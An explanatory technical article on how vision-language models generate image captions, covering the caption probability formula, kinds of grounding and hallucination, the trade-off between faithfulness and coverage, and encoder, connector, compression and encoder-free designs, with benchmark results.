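# Describing images with deep learning: how the systems work and how faithful their descriptions are

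## The task of describing an image, and three meanings of grounding

Image captioning is the task of producing a text, from one sentence to several paragraphs long, that describes a picture. Most programs that write captions today are vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text as input and write text. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) presented one of the early neural captioners, built at Google, and gave helping visually impaired people use the web as a reason for building one. It also explained that captioning is harder than recognising objects because a description must express how the objects relate to each other, what they are like and what is going on. A list of labels such as "kettle, stove, cup" leaves this information out.

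Many earlier systems ran object detectors and inserted the results into hand-written sentence templates. Vinyals and colleagues replaced that pipeline with a single network trained on pairs of images and sentences. Modern vision-language models (VLMs) use the same basic design with much larger components. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a patch of the image. A connector converts those vectors into image tokens, which a language model can process alongside words. The language model then generates the caption.

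An example photograph shows a kitchen with a red kettle on the stove. Next to the stove are two white cups, one printed with the word TEA. There is no microwave.

### The probability of a caption

Language models handle text as tokens, entries from a fixed vocabulary that are usually short words or pieces of longer ones. The model writes one token at a time, and each choice can draw on the image and on everything written so far. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on VLMs, gives the probability of a whole caption as

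$$p(\text{caption} \mid \mathbf{v}) = p(t_1 \mid \mathbf{v}) \times p(t_2 \mid t_1,\mathbf{v}) \times \cdots \times p(t_n \mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1},\mathbf{v})$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the sequence of image tokens and $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the caption. This is just the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any text. The modelling lies in the network that supplies each factor. Vinyals and colleagues used the same rule in 2014, and *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) still starts from it, with the user's question as one more thing to condition on. To get a factor, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Under greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, the program takes the most probable token, appends it and repeats.

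Suppose the caption so far reads "A red kettle on the". A model might give "stove" a probability of 0.7 and "counter" 0.2, with the remaining 0.1 spread over thousands of other tokens (these figures are made up). Greedy decoding picks "stove", and the next token's probability is then conditional on "stove" as well as on the photograph. Mistakes carry forward in the same way, so if the caption wrongly includes "microwave", every later token is conditional on that word.

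Without $\mathbf{v}$, the formula describes an ordinary language model, which assigns each possible next word a probability based only on wording and general knowledge. These probabilities are the language prior. Text about kitchens often mentions microwaves, so the prior for "microwave" after "next to the stove is a" may well be high, regardless of what the photograph shows.

Training sets the factors. The network receives an image with a reference caption, typically one that a person wrote or checked, and predicts each token of it from the image and the preceding correct tokens. The next-token loss adds up the penalties:

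$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\mathbf{v})$$

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if the probability was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's parameters to lower the sum of these penalties. The loss depends only on the probabilities given to the correct tokens, not on how the model arrived at them. A model that has learned to expect microwaves in kitchens therefore lowers its loss on every image of a kitchen that has one, even without using the pixels that show it. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about the inside of the network, that the loss contains no incentive to preserve image content in the image tokens.

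The network that computes the factors is nearly always a transformer, a stack of layers that hold one vector per token and revise all the vectors at each layer. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. In the definition from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, every position issues a query vector and offers a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares a query with all the keys, turns the comparison into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

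$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. In a captioning model, a position attends to image tokens and to earlier words. When the next word should be the colour of the kettle, a model working as intended puts large weights on the patches that show the kettle, and their values carry the information that it is red. A model can also put most of the weight on earlier words, and then it predicts the colour mainly from the prior.

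### Faithfulness, localisation and image dependence

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several properties of a caption. *GRILL* (2023), for instance, separated image grounding, which links text to a whole picture, from object grounding, which links a phrase to the object it names. Three properties need separate names because evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

A caption is faithful if the image supports every claim in it, where a claim is one checkable statement such as "the kettle is red". Any claim the image contradicts or fails to support is a hallucination. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, the report on a competition in detecting such errors, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that text-only models do not face this extra demand. For example, a caption that mentions a microwave is unfaithful if the image doesn't show one, even though kitchens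 often contain microwaves.

Localisation means linking a phrase to the region of the image it refers to, using a box, a point or a mask (an outline filled in pixel by pixel). Vo writes it as a choice of region, $p(r \mid I, e)$, the probability of region $r$ given image $I$ and expression $e$. Given "the cup with writing on it", the system should box that cup and not the other one. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, consider the older definition too narrow because it covers only phrases that pick out exactly one object. Their definition also covers questions and instructions that require the model to find something.

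Image dependence is a causal measure of how much removing or altering the image changes the text or its probability. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, call a model visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is absent or uninformative. In the caption formula, the test compares $p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\mathbf{v})$ with the same factor when a blank image, or no image, replaces $\mathbf{v}$. If the two are equal, the image did not affect the probability of that word.

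A description can be faithful to an image without depending on it. Asked to describe "this kitchen", a model can write "there is a stove" from the request alone. Even if the photograph does show a stove, the model would have written the same thing about a kitchen without one. Zafar and colleagues measured how large this effect can get, using 400 medical questions about images. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with reinforcement learning on medical images answered 58.8% correctly with the image and 54.8% without it. The original model scored 56.5% with the image and 34.5% without it. The two models perform similarly with images, and only removing the images shows how differently they reach their answers. Because each question had a small set of possible answers, some of the answers that stayed correct without the image were correct by chance, a problem that *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in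 Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises with removal tests in general. An open description leaves less room for chance, but a model can still fill it with stock phrases that don't depend on the image.

A misperception, by contrast, is wrong but does depend on the image. Suppose the light in a photograph is poor and the model writes "a brown kettle" when the kettle is another colour. If we replace the photograph with one of a green kettle, the colour word changes, so the text clearly depends on the image.

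The microwave is a harder case. A model might write "microwave" because the photograph shows a stove and cups, and such scenes usually include one. If the photograph is replaced with one of a beach, the word disappears. The word therefore depends on the image by a crude test, even though the image shows no microwave. *Evidence-RL* (2026) separates the possible causes of an answer into the evidence that supports it, irrelevant visual context, and language priors, and treats sensitivity to the image as a weaker property than dependence on the right evidence. That seems correct, and it means a removal test can show more reliably that a model ignored the picture than that it used the picture well.

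Localisation can succeed or fail independently of the other two kinds of grounding. A system can draw a perfect box around the kettle and still label it "blue kettle". In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B received an Audi logo with a fifth ring added. Its last-layer attention fell strongly on all five rings, but it answered "4". *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 wrong answers from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, to questions about whether some object was in the picture. In about 15% of them, attention was concentrated on the relevant object. Among correct answers, about 22% came with scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy, where there is no single region to find. Attention weights are only a proxy for localisation, since they are internal quantities and not boxes that the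 model outputs. But producing boxes does not reliably prevent errors either. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, trained models with and without localisation tasks and found little to no difference in how often their captions mentioned absent objects. When the models had to give a box for every object they mentioned, they mostly continued to invent objects and supplied boxes for them.

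### Five kinds of error

Descriptions can be unfaithful in different ways. A useful classification comes from SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 texts about images, written by models and humans, in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) kept the number of types small so that annotators could apply them consistently.

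| Type | Definition | In the kitchen photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | An object, property or event that is not in the image | "A microwave sits beside the stove" |
| Mischaracterisation | Something in the image, wrongly described | "A blue kettle", or "the kettle is in the sink" |
| Misreading | A wrong reading of text visible in the image | "A cup with the word SEA on it" |
| Miscounting | A wrong number of visible things | "Three cups" |
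| Other | An unsupported statement that fits none of these | "The second cup means that a guest is on the way" |

An error is an invention if the object does not exist, and a mischaracterisation if the object exists under another name or in another place. So "microwave" is an invention in the kitchen above, but if the model had mistaken a steel bread bin on the counter for a microwave, the same word would be a mischaracterisation. To choose between the two, an annotator has to infer what the model was describing, and Mickus and colleagues report that labels differed most often on this choice. A wrong number copied from a price tag is a misreading, because the error came from reading text rather than counting objects. A quotation from a sign that does not exist is an invention.

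The "other" category is for whatever the remaining categories don't cover, and the guidelines told annotators to use it sparingly. The example in the table is debatable, because an annotator could call the expected guest an invented event. The published cases are no clearer. In one from Vázquez and colleagues, a model described a protest banner in Arabic as containing a fraction and an equation. Two of the three annotators labeled the passage "other", and the third marked parts of it as misreading.

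A statement that nobody could verify from the picture also counts as an error, even if it happens to be true. For example, "this is a beach in Thailand" is an error for a generic tropical beach, but "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is visible in the background. Under the guidelines, annotators judge hedged claims as if they were unhedged. In "it looks like there is a microwave", they leave "it looks like" unmarked and judge whether there is a microwave.

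### Why faithfulness and coverage pull against each other

Mickus and colleagues state that their scheme measures correctness but not coverage. Coverage is the share of the visible content, or of the content listed in a reference caption, that a caption mentions. The caption "A kitchen" is flawless by the SHEEP standard, even though it gives no details.

Suppose a reference for the photograph lists five facts: a stove, a kettle, its red colour, two cups, and the word TEA. The caption "a red kettle on a stove" includes three of the five and nothing false, so it is faithful with 60% coverage. A longer caption includes all five but adds a microwave that isn't there, so it has full coverage and one hallucination. Which is better depends on what the reader needs. Someone looking for the cups needs the longer caption, but it would mislead someone looking for a way to heat soup. *A Glance Is All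 You Need* (2026) gives a similar example, the caption "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp". Everything in it is true, but it leaves out the cat's markings, the notebook, the grain of the wood and most of what distinguishes the picture from many others.

A more detailed caption is more likely to contain an error, partly because it makes more claims. If a model gets each claim right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, a caption with five claims is free of error about 77% of the time and a caption with twenty claims about 36% of the time. Longer captions also make harder claims. After naming the large, obvious things, they have to describe small objects, materials and spatial relations, where the visual evidence is weaker and the language prior has more influence.

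In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the detailed captions of six models into quarters and checked each quarter against claims from human reference captions. On average, the share of text that contradicted the reference was about 10 percentage points higher in the middle half, where the models turned to finer attributes and relations, than in the first quarter. But in three of the six models, the last quarter contained fewer contradictions than the first. Text that matched nothing in the reference grew from 10% of the first quarter to 28% of the last, and much of it was like "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant". Some of this unmatched text may be correct detail that the human writer left out, so 28% probably overestimates the filler. Still, a vague ending is one way to avoid errors, though it leaves more of the image undescribed.

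Training can also push a model to avoid errors by saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports experiments that used reinforcement learning to raise the single mark a judge model, a model that scores other models' captions, gave each whole caption. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions omitted more facts and became much shorter. A single mark cannot show whether a caption improved because it was more accurate or because it said less. *ReflectCAP* (2026) finds the same imbalance across the literature, where many remedies for hallucination improve accuracy without a comparable gain in coverage. Geigle and colleagues consider correct but uninformative captions no more desirable than captions with hallucinations, so they argue for reading any hallucination score alongside a measure of how much the caption tells.

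## How a picture becomes input to a language model

In the caption formula, $\mathbf{v}$ stands for everything the language model receives about the photograph. If a detail is missing from $\mathbf{v}$, the model can only get it right by guessing. In 2014, $\mathbf{v}$ was a single vector for the whole picture, but today it is usually a sequence of dozens to thousands of image tokens.

### Captioning networks from 2014 to 2018

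The captioner that Vinyals and colleagues built in 2014 had two parts. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over an image and combines their responses layer by layer, reduced the photograph to one vector. A recurrent network, which keeps a single state vector and updates it after each word, then wrote the caption. It received the image vector only once, before the first word, so its state had to retain all the image information needed for later words. Supplying the image again at every step made the results worse, which Vinyals and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

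For the kitchen photograph, one vector of a few hundred numbers had to hold the kettle, its colour, both cups and the word TEA. Xu, Ba and colleagues relaxed this limit in *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015). They took features from an earlier stage of a convolutional network, where the image is still a grid of 14 by 14 positions, and kept all 196 vectors $a_1,\dots,a_{196}$. Before each word $t$, a small network compared the current state with every position and produced weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ that add up to 1. The recurrent network then received the weighted average

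$$z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{t,i}\, a_i$$

This form of attention, which came two years before the transformer, changes the weights from word to word, so the average can come mostly from the kettle when the next word is "kettle" and mostly from the cups a few words later.

The cells of a regular grid don't follow the boundaries of objects. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2018) replaced the grid positions with regions from an object detector. Each detected box contributed one vector, and attention assigned weights to the boxes. Early vision-language transformers such as ViLBERT and LXMERT kept these region features, as Vo notes. The design's weakness is that anything the detector fails to box has no vector of its own. If it boxes the cups but not the word TEA printed on one of them, the word reaches the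 language model only as part of that cup's vector, if at all. Current systems have gone back to a grid, with far more positions and a different network to process them.

### Patches and the vision encoder

Most current VLMs pass the image through a separate vision encoder before the language model. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey from Tencent, still call this the dominant approach. The encoder is nearly always a vision transformer. It cuts the image into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. A 14-pixel patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 588 numbers. A learned matrix $W$ turns this list $p_i$ into a vector, and the network adds a second vector $e_i$ that encodes the patch's position:

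$$x_i = W p_i + e_i$$

Without $e_i$ the network could not tell whether the kettle was above or below the stove, because attention by itself ignores order. The patch vectors then go through a stack of transformer layers, where each patch can attend to every other. A patch from the middle of the kettle contains only red pixels, but after a few layers its vector can also carry information from the spout and the handle, which makes it recognisable as part of a kettle.

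Developers rarely start from an untrained encoder. The usual starting point is a network that learned to match images with texts, as in CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each produces one vector per input. For a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ texts, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. Training lowers

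$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

together with the same expression with images and texts exchanged. The number $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. The loss falls when each image is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, which is why researchers call the method contrastive. SigLIP, a later variant from Google, drops the comparison across the batch and treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. Its successor SigLIP 2 adds a captioning task and self-supervised tasks on the image alone. SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion image-text samples, a figure that Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, use to show how much earlier training goes uncounted when a comparison treats a pretrained encoder as free.

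A known weakness of contrastive training is that an encoder can reach a low loss while representing a scene as something like an unordered bag of words. The words "kitchen" and "kettle" are usually enough to pick the right text for the kitchen photograph out of thousands of unrelated ones, so the number of cups and which object is red hardly ever matter. The extra tasks in SigLIP 2 are one response, and further training together with a language model is another.

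Developers differ in how much further they train the encoder. Google DeepMind keeps the encoders in its Gemma 4 models frozen. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) starts Qwen3-VL's encoder from SigLIP 2 and continues to train it on images of varying resolution. The team first trains only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trains all the parts together. DeepSeek (2026) trained its own vision transformer from scratch for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

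### Three ways to connect the encoder to the language model

The encoder's vectors have the wrong length for the language model, and there are usually too many of them. The connector has to deal with both problems.

The most common connector today is an MLP projector, a small network of two or so layers that works on each location separately. It first merges neighbouring vectors to reduce the number of tokens. Qwen3-VL joins each block of 2 by 2 encoder vectors into one long vector, and a two-layer MLP maps it to the width of the language model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash merges blocks of 3 by 3 in a step called pixel-unshuffle, which loses no information because it only rearranges numbers. Nine vectors of length $d$ become one vector of length $9d$, so a grid of 96 by 96 vectors would become a grid of 32 by 32. The MLP that follows can lose information because it compresses the long vector to the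 language model's fixed width. DeepSeek uses the ninefold reduction to accept images of up to about 1344 by 1344 pixels.

A query transformer, or resampler, starts from a fixed set of learned query vectors, for example 64. Each query attends to the whole output of the encoder and returns one image token. The number of tokens doesn't depend on the size of the image, which makes the amount of computation predictable. But the queries are the same for every picture, and none has a fixed place in the image, so the network has to learn from data where things are.

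*LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two connectors using the same encoder, language model, training data and number of tokens. With fourfold compression and 8 million training samples, the MLP averaged 71.7 on eight benchmarks and the resampler 64.8. With sixteenfold compression and 16 million samples, the averages were 70.8 and 70.4. Fang and colleagues attribute the MLP's lead to merging neighbours, which preserves the spatial layout. The smaller gap in the second comparison fits that explanation, since a resampler has more opportunity to learn the layout from more data, but the compression rate also differed between the two comparisons.

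Cross-attention, used in DeepMind's Flamingo, keeps image vectors out of the text sequence altogether. Some layers of the language model get an extra module in which each text position $i$ collects information from the visual vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$. In Vo's notation,

$$\mathrm{CrossAttn}(h_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_{ij}\, W_V^{\mathrm{vis}} v_j$$

where $h_i$ is the vector at the text position, $W_V^{\mathrm{vis}}$ is a learned matrix and the weights $\beta_{ij}$ come from comparing the text position with each visual vector. The module adds its result to $h_i$. This keeps the sequence short, and the original language model can stay frozen. *CASA* (2025) lists what changes in comparison with inserting image tokens among the words. Inserted tokens pass through every layer of the language model and receive updates there, while the visual vectors in cross-attention stay as the encoder left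 them. Inserted image tokens also share one set of attention weights with the preceding words. A layer can therefore shift nearly all its weight from the picture to the text. In a cross-attention module the weights on the image always add up to 1, although the layer can still make the result too small to matter.

Qwen3-VL inserts image tokens and also passes image features to the language model by a second route, called DeepStack. Usually the language model receives only the output of the encoder's last layer. Earlier layers retain more detail about edges, textures and other local patterns, some of which may be lost by the last layer. DeepStack takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes each through its own merger, and adds the results to the language model's vectors at the image positions, one level in each of the language model's first three layers. Because these positions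 already exist, the sequence does not get longer.

### From 1,024 patches to 64 tokens

OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4.6* is a model for phones that combines a SigLIP 2 encoder with a language model of 0.8 billion parameters. Opus and Lu (2026), in *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU*, rebuilt it step by step for a graphics card from 2011, and their account gives all the numbers for following one image through. The input is a square of 448 by 448 pixels, and the patches are 14 pixels wide:

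$$\frac{448}{14} = 32, \qquad 32 \times 32 = 1024 \text{ patches}$$

After the sixth of the encoder's 27 layers, a merger lets the four patches in each 2-by-2 block exchange information, joins their vectors of length 1,152 into one of length 4,608, and reduces that to length 1,152, leaving 256 vectors. The remaining 21 layers process these vectors, and a second 2-by-2 merge produces 64 vectors of length 1,024, the width of the language model. Together, the two merges reduce the number of vectors sixteenfold, and each image token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

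Merging early reduces computation inside the encoder. Attention compares every position with every other, so 256 positions need a sixteenth of the comparisons that 1,024 need. The design comes from *LLaVA-UHD v4*, where Fang and colleagues report 55.8% less computation for encoding, with about the same accuracy as a model that did all its merging at the end.

A square of 56 by 56 pixels contains 9,408 colour values, and the token that replaces it has 1,024 numbers. This reduction hardly matters for an empty stretch of wall, but it can matter for small print. In *Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?*, Lin, Parker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a building whose shape survives compression while the small address on it does not.

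They also explain why the language model cannot repair such a loss. Suppose two photographs of the kitchen differ only in the printing on the cup, TEA in one and SEA in the other, and compression gives both the same 64 tokens. The language model then has identical inputs, so for the same request it assigns identical probabilities to every caption. Any word it reports for the cup is right for at most one of the photographs. Better training of the language model cannot change this, but a different compressor can, even with the same number of tokens. In their toy case, an image consists of two yes-or-no facts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the compressor outputs one number. If that number is $x_1$, the language model can answer questions about $x_1$ but must guess about $x_2$, and the reverse holds if it is $x_2$.

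The argument holds only when the tokens are identical, and Lin and colleagues do not claim that real compressors often produce identical tokens. Two very similar token sequences may still differ enough for the language model to tell the images apart. An error about small print can also arise later, if the language model does not use a detail that the tokens still contain.

Benchmarks show the expected losses, which are larger on tests that depend on reading text. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues with sliced images and 8 million training samples, raising compression from fourfold to sixteenfold lowered scores by 4.5 points on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and by 1.5 points on the English version of MMBench, a test with general questions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for the same models with limits of 1,120 and 280 image tokens. With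 the lower limit, the 31-billion-parameter model's score fell from 92.0 to 82.8 on InfographicVQA, which has questions about posters full of small text and figures, but only from 76.9 to 75.8 on MMMU Pro, a set of university-level problems with images.

Gemma loses detail in a different way from MiniCPM. Each Gemma image token stands for 48 by 48 pixels whatever the setting, and the program shrinks the image until it fits the token limit. A limit of 280 tokens allows about 645,000 pixels, or a square roughly 800 pixels wide. Shrinking the image blurs the small print before the encoder receives it.

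### Slicing large images

Suppose the kitchen photograph is 1,344 pixels wide and high, and the letters of TEA are 42 pixels tall. If the program shrinks the whole picture to 448 pixels, the letters end up 14 pixels tall, the height of one patch. Slicing avoids this by cutting the photograph into nine squares of 448 pixels, encoding each separately, and adding a shrunken overview of the whole scene. In the slices the letters are still 42 pixels tall, or three patches. The ten images take 64 tokens each, 640 in total, while the shrunken photograph alone takes 64. Without compression the ten images would take 10,240 tokens, which is why slicing is combined with compression.

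MiniCPM-V-4.6 uses up to nine slices by default, but OpenBMB recommends a limit of 36 for still images. The model also has a fourfold compression mode for finer detail, which turns each 448-pixel square into 256 tokens. Anyone comparing the model's captions needs to know both settings, because one photograph can become anywhere from 64 to several thousand tokens.

Slicing can cut an object such as a kettle in two, and the encoder then processes each half without information from the other. The alternative is to encode the whole image at its original resolution, which *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) describes as preserving spatial information across the image. Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both take this approach and accept images at varying resolutions.

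Fang and colleagues found that slicing images gave better average results than encoding them whole, although many researchers had assumed that slicing was a compromise to save computation. They kept the encoder, the training data and the compression rate the same. The whole-image version could also use large images, so the comparison was not simply between sharp and blurred input. Slicing scored higher on average in all four settings, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Its lead was 3.6 to 5.5 points on OCRBench and 0.6 to 7.0 points on HallBench, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations. With an encoder pretrained specifically for whole images at their original resolution, slicing still led by 1.3 to 1.4 points on average.

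They think slicing helps because an encoder working on one slice can devote all its capacity to local patterns. Results on the general benchmarks were less clear. For example, encoding the whole image did better on both versions of MMBench with fourfold compression and 4 million samples. The team that made the comparison also developed MiniCPM-V, which relies on slicing. Slicing's advantage looks solid for text and other small details, but none of the eight benchmarks measures the quality of long captions.

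### Models without a vision encoder

Some recent models leave out the encoder and give pixels to the language model almost directly. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 cuts the image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels, multiplies each by a single matrix, adds an encoding of the square's coordinates and normalises the result. This step has 35 million parameters and replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes this model and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large models with public weights that handle text, audio and images this way. NEO, an earlier family from *From Pixels to Words* (2025), learned from 390 million image-text examples and greatly narrowed the gap to models with encoders. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) extends NEO to multiple images and video.

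This design is attractive because it is simple. One network handles everything, with no separately trained component that selects the important details in advance. But the language model has to learn vision from scratch, with only the loss on words as a training signal.

Gemma's own scores suggest that working without an encoder is harder when the model gets fewer image tokens. With 1,120 image tokens, the encoder-free 12B model scored 88.4 on InfographicVQA, close to the 89.3 of the 26B model, which has an encoder. With 280 tokens, the 12B model dropped to 58.7, while the 26B model dropped only to 77.8. On document parsing at 280 tokens, the 12B model made more errors than Gemma's much smaller 4.5B model, which has an encoder. The models also differ in size and design, so the scores alone cannot show that the missing encoder is the cause.

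Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, set up a controlled comparison. They used language models of 11 sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion parameters in total, of which between 71 million and 2.4 billion are active for any one token. One family had a SigLIP 2 encoder, which continued to train along with the language model. The other had only a linear projection of the patches. Data, training settings and the number of image tokens per picture were the same. For each family they fitted the lowest loss that a training budget $C$ can buy,

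$$L^*(C) = E + K C^{-\gamma}$$

where $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and $K$ and $\gamma$ describe how fast the rest shrinks. They measured $C$ in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in training.

On plain text, the curves of the two families nearly coincide. On text that accompanies images, the encoder-free models had a higher loss at every budget in the experiment, but their loss fell faster as the budget grew. At the largest budget, they needed about 1.6 times as much computation as the other family to reach the same loss. If the curves are extended, they cross at $6.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, with an 80% interval from $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{22}$. Developers often train a model on more data than is optimal for its size, because a smaller model takes less computation to run. With five times the optimal amount of data, the estimate rises to $1.2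 \times 10^{22}$. Both figures are small by current standards. Chen and colleagues estimate that training the large model Kimi K2.5 took about $10^{25}$ FLOPs.

Fitting each topic separately, instead of averaging across them, shows that encoder-free models catch up first on science and mathematics problems, then on charts, and considerably later on screenshots, documents and captions. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple diagram contains little visual information beyond a few symbols, and that the rest of the problem is language and reasoning. Captioning needs rich representations of natural images, which a pretrained encoder supplies from the start. The overall figure near $10^{22}$ is therefore a poor guide to when an encoder-free model would describe photographs as well as a model with a pretrained encoder. It is also an extrapolation that holds only if the fitted curves keep their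 shape beyond the measured range.

The training curves suggest how these models learn to use images. The loss fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. In the models with 8 billion parameters, the share of attention going to image tokens in layer 12 rose from 0.217 before the drop to 0.645 after it. Chen and colleagues suspect a circular problem. The loss applies only to words, so image tokens receive a training signal only if words attend to them, but training doesn't favor attending to them until they carry useful information.

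### Visual information gain

A comparison of losses cannot separate better use of the picture from better knowledge of language. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measure the picture's contribution separately. They compute the loss on the same text three times: with the real image, with a uniform grey image of the same size, and with the real image after its patches have changed places at random. The visual information gain (VIG) is the loss with the uniform image minus the loss with the real one, and it splits into two parts:

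$$\underbrace{L_{\text{uniform}} - L_{\text{real}}}_{\text{VIG}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{uniform}} - L_{\text{shuffled}})}_{\text{global information}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{real}})}_{\text{layout information}}$$

Shuffling an image's patches keeps every patch but destroys their arrangement. A shuffled kitchen photograph still contains global information, such as a lot of red and some shiny metal, which may be enough to make "kitchen" more likely. It loses layout information, such as the fact that the red patches form a kettle and that the kettle is on the stove. The word TEA is also layout information if its letters span more than one patch.

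The gain is in nats, the unit of next-token loss computed with natural logarithms. A gain of 0.7 nats means that the image doubles the probability of the correct token, on geometric average across tokens.

Ge and colleagues trained encoder-free models with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, half from text alone and half from images with text. They also trained a 323-million-parameter model with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder in front. The table compares its losses with those of the encoder-free model of the same size, in nats per text token.

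| Text and model | Uniform image | Shuffled image | Real image | Global information | Layout information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, no encoder | 3.29 | 2.84 | 2.61 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Captions, SigLIP 2 | 3.61 | 2.85 | 2.12 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Documents, no encoder | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Documents, SigLIP 2 | 1.75 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

The two models have nearly the same loss on shuffled images, so the encoder helps only when the arrangement is intact. This was true for five of the six image types in the study. On charts, the model with the encoder did slightly worse on shuffled images. The encoder therefore lowers the loss almost entirely by providing information about layout.

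Total VIG is a poor way to compare two models because a higher loss on uniform images raises it without any improvement in the captions. The model with the encoder has the higher loss in the column for uniform images, probably because it learned to rely on the picture. The difference in layout information avoids this problem here, because it nearly equals the difference in loss on real images.

The document rows show that a model's loss can fall without the model making much more use of the image. Between 1 and 40 billion training tokens, the encoder-free model's loss on documents fell by 0.83 nats. Replacing the image with a uniform one never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats during that period, so nearly all the improvement was in modelling language. In another pair of runs, two models with 158 million parameters reached almost the same overall loss, 1.433 and 1.432, after training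 with different batch sizes, but on captions one had 0.20 nats of layout information and the other 0.27.

Ge and colleagues checked the measure against actual answers. For digits in answers about documents, they counted how often the model ranked the correct digit first, given the correct text up to that point. With the SigLIP 2 encoder, accuracy was 62% with a uniform image, when the model could use only the question and the preceding text, and 90% with the real image. Without the encoder, the real image added only 2 to 3 points.

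Three substitutes for the pretrained encoder failed to provide the same layout information. Doubling the document text in training left layout information on documents at 0.04 nats. Reducing the patch size to 16 pixels lowered it to 0.01 nats for the same number of training tokens. A copy of the SigLIP 2 architecture, trained from scratch alongside the language model, had 0.007 nats after 8 billion tokens, compared with 0.018 for the plain projection. Ge and colleagues conclude that, in this early phase of training, the encoder's contribution comes from its pretrained weights.

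They also applied VIG to 19 released checkpoints, using the same documents, and found limits to how far this result extends. Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, all without an encoder, had 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information. That is about ten times as much as the small encoder-free models had, and it overlaps with the 0.65 to 0.82 nats of recent models with encoders. LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, which has an encoder but shrinks every image to 336 pixels, had only 0.19. Layout information also rises over the released training stages of a single model, from 0.27 to 0.72 nats in Mono-InternVL-2B. Encoder-free models can evidently learn to read. The large models may start from a pretrained language model, use far more image-text data, and train in stages, so it is unclear which of these differences from the small models matters. The comparison also covers only documents, so it doesn't show whether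 encoder-free models have caught up on captions, one of the topics where Chen and colleagues expect them to be late.

Brown and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, reach a different conclusion about pretraining. They trained every component from scratch and gave each design the same total budget, including what was used to pretrain an encoder. An encoder that learned together with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. Leaving out the encoder lowered scores. In one comparison with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the average score fell from 44.4 to 39.0 on questions about images, and from 38.2 to 25.2 on text and charts. Adding the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters to the language model, to be shared by words and image tokens, did not help. Adding them to the first eight layers and using them only for image tokens raised the average to 45.0. They attribute the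 benefit to having parameters that serve vision alone.

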